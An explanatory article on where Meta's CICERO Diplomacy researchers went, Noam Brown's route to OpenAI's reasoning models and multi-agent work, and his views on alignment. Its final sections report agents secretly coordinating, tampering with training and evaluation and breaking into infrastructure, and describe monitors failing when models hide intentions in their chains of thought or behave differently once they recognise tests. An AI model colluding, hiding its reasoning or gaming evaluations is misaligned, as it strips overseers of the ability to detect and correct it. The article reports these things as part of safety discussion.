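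Both sides of the dispute favour more openness outside board games. Park and colleagues call for laws that would make it clear when people are dealing with an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues cite rules requiring bots to identify themselves in commerce and politics as one protection against manipulation, and they wanted more research on such protections before anyone used CICERO's methods in the real world.

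## Where did the members go afterwards?

Several of CICERO's researchers moved to companies that build general-purpose language models. Noam Brown, whose path is the best documented, joined OpenAI in 2023, helped develop its first reasoning models, and by 2026 was working on large teams of AI agents. The Diplomacy project helped convince him that reasoning models were needed, but they work very differently from CICERO, and OpenAI had started on the problem before he arrived.

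### AI companies, universities and Meta

The table covers the researchers and managers whose later jobs are best established. It leaves out the Diplomacy players and the two people who collected data.

| Member | Next known post | Latest known post | Main work since CICERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Brown | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Reasoning models, teams of agents |
| Adam Lerer | DeepMind, 2023 | DeepMind, 2023 | Not established |
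| Stephen Roller | Character.AI, undated | Thinking Machines Lab, undated | Training large language models |
| Anton Bakhtin | Anthropic, by 2024 | Meta, reported July 2025 | Claude 3 |
| Gabriele Farina | MIT, undated | MIT, undated | Computational game theory |
| Alexander H. Miller | Meta, March 2023 | Meta, March 2023 | Managing research engineers |

Roller was a leading member of FAIR's language-model and dialogue teams. He went on to lead pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, at Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. He then became a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and later moved to Thinking Machines Lab.

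Before he left Meta, Lerer also worked with the company's protein team on machine learning for biology, according to his website. One of their papers, from 2022, was on inverse folding, which means finding a sequence of amino acids that will fold into a given shape.

Bakhtin may have gone back to Meta. According to IQ.wiki's *Anton Bakhtin*, he worked on the Claude 3 models at Anthropic and was then reported in July 2025 to be among the researchers Meta was hiring for a new superintelligence division. A wiki is weak evidence for a move like this, so his return to Meta is less certain than his earlier moves. He also worked on a 2023 evaluation paper about measuring whose opinions on global issues language models represent, which a computer-science bibliography lists under *Anton Bakhtin*.

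Farina lists an MIT contact address on his page for the paper by Bakhtin and colleagues, though he doesn't state his post there.

Miller was still at Meta four months after the CICERO announcement. He told SuperDataScience that his work hadn't affected a specific product in his nearly eight years there, but that his next project might. He thought CICERO's methods could suit virtual assistants and video-game characters. He said a guard at a city gate could chat like any language model, but a king who wants a monster killed needs goals to talk about.

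Eight more members have likely but unconfirmed destinations: Alexander Wei at OpenAI, working on its 2025 mathematics-olympiad result; Hugh Zhang at Scale AI; Colin Flaherty at Augment Code; Adithya Renduchintala at NVIDIA; Weiyan Shi at Northeastern University; Daniel Fried at Carnegie Mellon; and Mike Lewis and Emily Dinan on Meta's Llama language models. Fried's is the safest guess, since the CICERO paper already listed a Carnegie Mellon affiliation for him. This section has no information on Jonathan Gray, Hengyuan Hu, Athul Paul Jacob, Mojtaba Komeili, Minae Kwon, Joe Spisak or David Wu, though their later work may well be public. These gaps make it impossible to say what share of the team left Meta.

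### Brown's path from games to reasoning models

Brown's main lesson from games was that a program plays much better if it computes for longer before it acts. Researchers call this test-time or inference-time compute, as distinct from the compute used in training. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), he said that in poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy the extra computation had helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. This is a broad estimate across several games, not a measurement of CICERO, but the gap between SearchBot and the imitation policy it started from is an example of the kind of improvement he meant.

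In late 2021, when language models still answered immediately, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked Brown over a meal when he expected artificial general intelligence. Brown said it was quite far off, because language models were very general but had no equally general way to reason. He thought developers would run out of money for bigger models before size alone produced superintelligence. Sutskever agreed that something else was needed but suggested it might not be so hard to find. Brown told Latent Space that he had been wrong about how long it would take.

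Noam Brown was still at FAIR in February 2023, when he said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* that developers were spending more and more on training while the amount of computation used for each answer stayed fixed. He said the methods for using more computation per answer in poker and Go were "relatively domain specific", and that a truly general method could bring huge gains.

Poker shows why those methods were hard to generalise. A program for two-player Texas Hold'em can keep track of every hand its opponent might hold, because two hidden cards allow only 1,326 combinations. In Stratego, a board game where each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, Brown put the number of possibilities at close to 40 factorial, a 48-digit number. The true number is much lower because many of the pieces are identical, but it is still far too large to list. Brown said it was more valuable to work on general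 reasoning than to extend the poker techniques one game at a time.

After Brown joined OpenAI, evidence for a general method built up gradually, and around October or November 2023 he became convinced that the company had found one. His colleagues disagreed about its importance and its purpose. Many had taken up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, because they expected to run short of training data, not mainly to make models think for longer. Scaling up the method also meant taking computing power from other projects. Brown recalled that one colleague left for a competitor thinking OpenAI was overrating the method, but changed their mind after seeing how the competitor's staff reacted to the announcement.

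OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, which lets it work through different cases, rule some out and build on what it has found. Brown says performance on almost any reasoning benchmark improves as the model thinks for longer. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Noam Brown* (2026), introduces him as one of o1's "foundational contributors". As with CICERO, the credit is shared, and Brown gives much of it to Sutskever and others who were at OpenAI before him.

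Brown also kept playing Diplomacy, and won the world championship in 2025. He had first studied the game closely to debug the team's programs, because he couldn't otherwise tell whether a strange move was a mistake or brilliant. He told Latent Space that he hadn't used CICERO in the tournament, though watching it play had given him ideas.

### Did CICERO lead to reasoning models?

CICERO is only loosely connected to OpenAI's reasoning models. Brown's work on Diplomacy and other games persuaded him to look for a general way of reasoning, and he then worked on the OpenAI models that provided one. If Wei's post at OpenAI is confirmed, he would be a second link between the two projects.

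Brown wasn't the only member of the team thinking along these lines. In March 2023, eighteen months before o1, Miller told SuperDataScience that he wanted to find out how to get better results from a language model by using more computation at inference. He said CICERO did this in a way, because its planner gave the language model something sensible to talk about, but he called that description "way oversimplifying". He also saw a lot of room for improving language models with reinforcement learning and planning. Because he said this before there were reasoning models, it is stronger evidence than a later recollection would be, since people tend to remember their old projects as leading up to their new ones.

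The dates make it less likely, however, that CICERO led directly to OpenAI's reasoning models. Brown's conversation with Sutskever took place about a year before CICERO was published, so the finished program can't have convinced him. His evidence then came from poker, Hanabi and the earlier Diplomacy work. He later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had already been working on reinforcement learning with reasoning in mind. They hadn't yet produced a reasoning model, but Brown says the later success built on their work.

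CICERO chose moves with a planner built for Diplomacy, so more planning could improve its moves but couldn't help it with anything outside the game. A reasoning model instead thinks in text, so it can attempt any problem that someone can describe to it.

Both projects used reinforcement learning, but in different ways. In CICERO, self-play trained the part that judged positions and moves, while the dialogue model learned by imitating people. Developers of reasoning models apply reinforcement learning to the language model itself, so that it gets better at thinking in text.

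The CICERO team probably couldn't have built a reasoning model from the language model it had. Brown told Latent Space that a model has to be fairly capable before extra thinking helps, and that GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have gained almost nothing from it. CICERO's dialogue model was less than twice the size of the largest GPT-2, and Brown said its quality had been a serious bottleneck. CICERO would sometimes deny having sent a message that was still in the chat and accuse the other player of lying.

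Brown has since moved away from an idea that was central to CICERO's design, that a program should explicitly model other agents, as CICERO did with piKL. He used to think this was obviously necessary, but he now expects large models to learn for themselves that other agents have motives and make their own choices.

The second is the harness, meaning software built around a model to help it with a task. Brown thinks it is best to have no harness, because a more capable model will eventually make it unnecessary. He pointed out that developers had built elaborate systems that called ordinary language models many times to imitate reasoning, and that reasoning models then did better without them. CICERO, with its planner, intents and filters, was largely a harness around a small language model. By this standard, reasoning models replaced CICERO's approach more than they continued it.

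Brown still draws on one lesson from Diplomacy. He is sceptical of some researchers' hope that language models will become superhuman through self-play, as Go programs did, because the guarantee behind self-play in Go doesn't hold outside two-player zero-sum games. He said that self-play in other settings can produce very strange behaviour, as his team had seen with DORA.

Brown said many people interested in AI safety liked CICERO because its language model talked about specific moves from a separate planner, which made its behaviour easier to steer and interpret. Several researchers told him that this could be a good way to make AI systems safe. This is Brown's own recollection, and Park and colleagues viewed the program much less favourably. Still, anyone with access to CICERO's intents could check a message against the plan it was supposed to follow.

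### Teams of agents

By 2025 Brown was working on a multi-agent team at OpenAI. He explained the motivation to Latent Space by comparing today's AI systems to people in the Stone Age, who had much the same brains as people today but couldn't build computers or go to the Moon. He argued that the difference came from billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years, and that a large population of AI systems might likewise achieve far more by building up a civilisation of their own.

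Teams also have a more immediate use, which is getting answers faster. Brown told Patel in September 2026 that letting one model think for longer eventually becomes impractical because nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Several agents can work on parts of a problem at the same time, though this is less efficient because no single agent has the whole context.

The interview took place shortly after OpenAI had used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents ran for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Patel compared this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years, which assumes that a person thinks at about 260 tokens a minute, roughly the speed of fast speech.

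Brown gave the multi-agent system less than 10% of the credit for this result, according to Xu Chao's (许超) Chinese report on the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* ("88 hours equals one person thinking for 4,000 years"). Brown thought most of the credit belonged to a very capable general model. This is an informed guess, because OpenAI hadn't tried the problem with a single agent. Testing it properly at that scale would be extremely expensive.

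The measurements are better for small teams of agents. On some benchmarks, four agents reach the answer in half the time one agent needs, at twice the total cost. The benefit depends on the task. Brown said mathematics and web research divide up well, but he doubted that 10,000 agents would be much use for writing a novel.

He had expected AI to progress quickly in mathematics, but not this quickly. He measured a problem's difficulty by how long it would take a human mathematician, and estimated that the problems AI could solve were getting about ten times harder each year. AI had gone from school problems that take five seconds to olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes. On that trend, he had expected it to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, in around 2028.

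### How would anyone know that a model is aligned?

Brown has spoken publicly about alignment, the problem of making a model's goals match what people intend. In April 2025, he presented the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* on behalf of Stephen McAleer, who argued that safety methods need to scale with the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Brown's own views are clearer in the interview with Patel.

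They discussed a case in which cooperation between agents had gone wrong. Xu reports that about 1,000 agents that were supposed to work separately during training found an unexpected way to communicate and began to coordinate without anyone noticing. Over about three months, they interfered with training and evaluation and finally broke into part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Brown suspected that the agents had learned to cooperate in earlier training and carried the habit over. He blamed the model's misaligned goals more than the use of multiple agents, but also acknowledged that the agents were not isolated well enough from other systems and that nobody was monitoring their chains of thought.

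Brown nevertheless defended training agents to cooperate rather than compete. Training them as opponents could teach them to deceive each other. He argued that if 1,000 agents all cooperate, the developers have one alignment problem to solve instead of 1,000. This is reasonable as long as they solve it, because a cooperative team with the wrong goal can do more damage than a single agent. He said people at OpenAI disagreed about the approach.

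A readable chain of thought should help people see when a model is planning to misbehave, but Brown warned that this evidence can deteriorate when developers act on it. If they penalise a model for writing down a bad intention, it may learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it. He said OpenAI had seen signs that chains of thought were becoming less useful for monitoring and was trying to find out why.

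Tests have a similar weakness. Brown described models that were given a mathematics problem and a folder containing the answer, and left the folder alone because they recognised it as a trap. Such models might behave differently when they don't recognise a test. Brown wanted the rate of cheating and scheming in evaluations to be close to zero, and said 1% wasn't low enough. But he acknowledged that researchers still have no reliable way to show that a model is aligned, and that the problem gets harder as models get better at recognising tests.

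Developers may also run out of time to test their models. Brown said companies were releasing new models about every two months, while the tasks models could handle were growing from hours to days and might eventually take months. A developer can't observe how a model behaves over a three-month task if it plans to release the model after two months.
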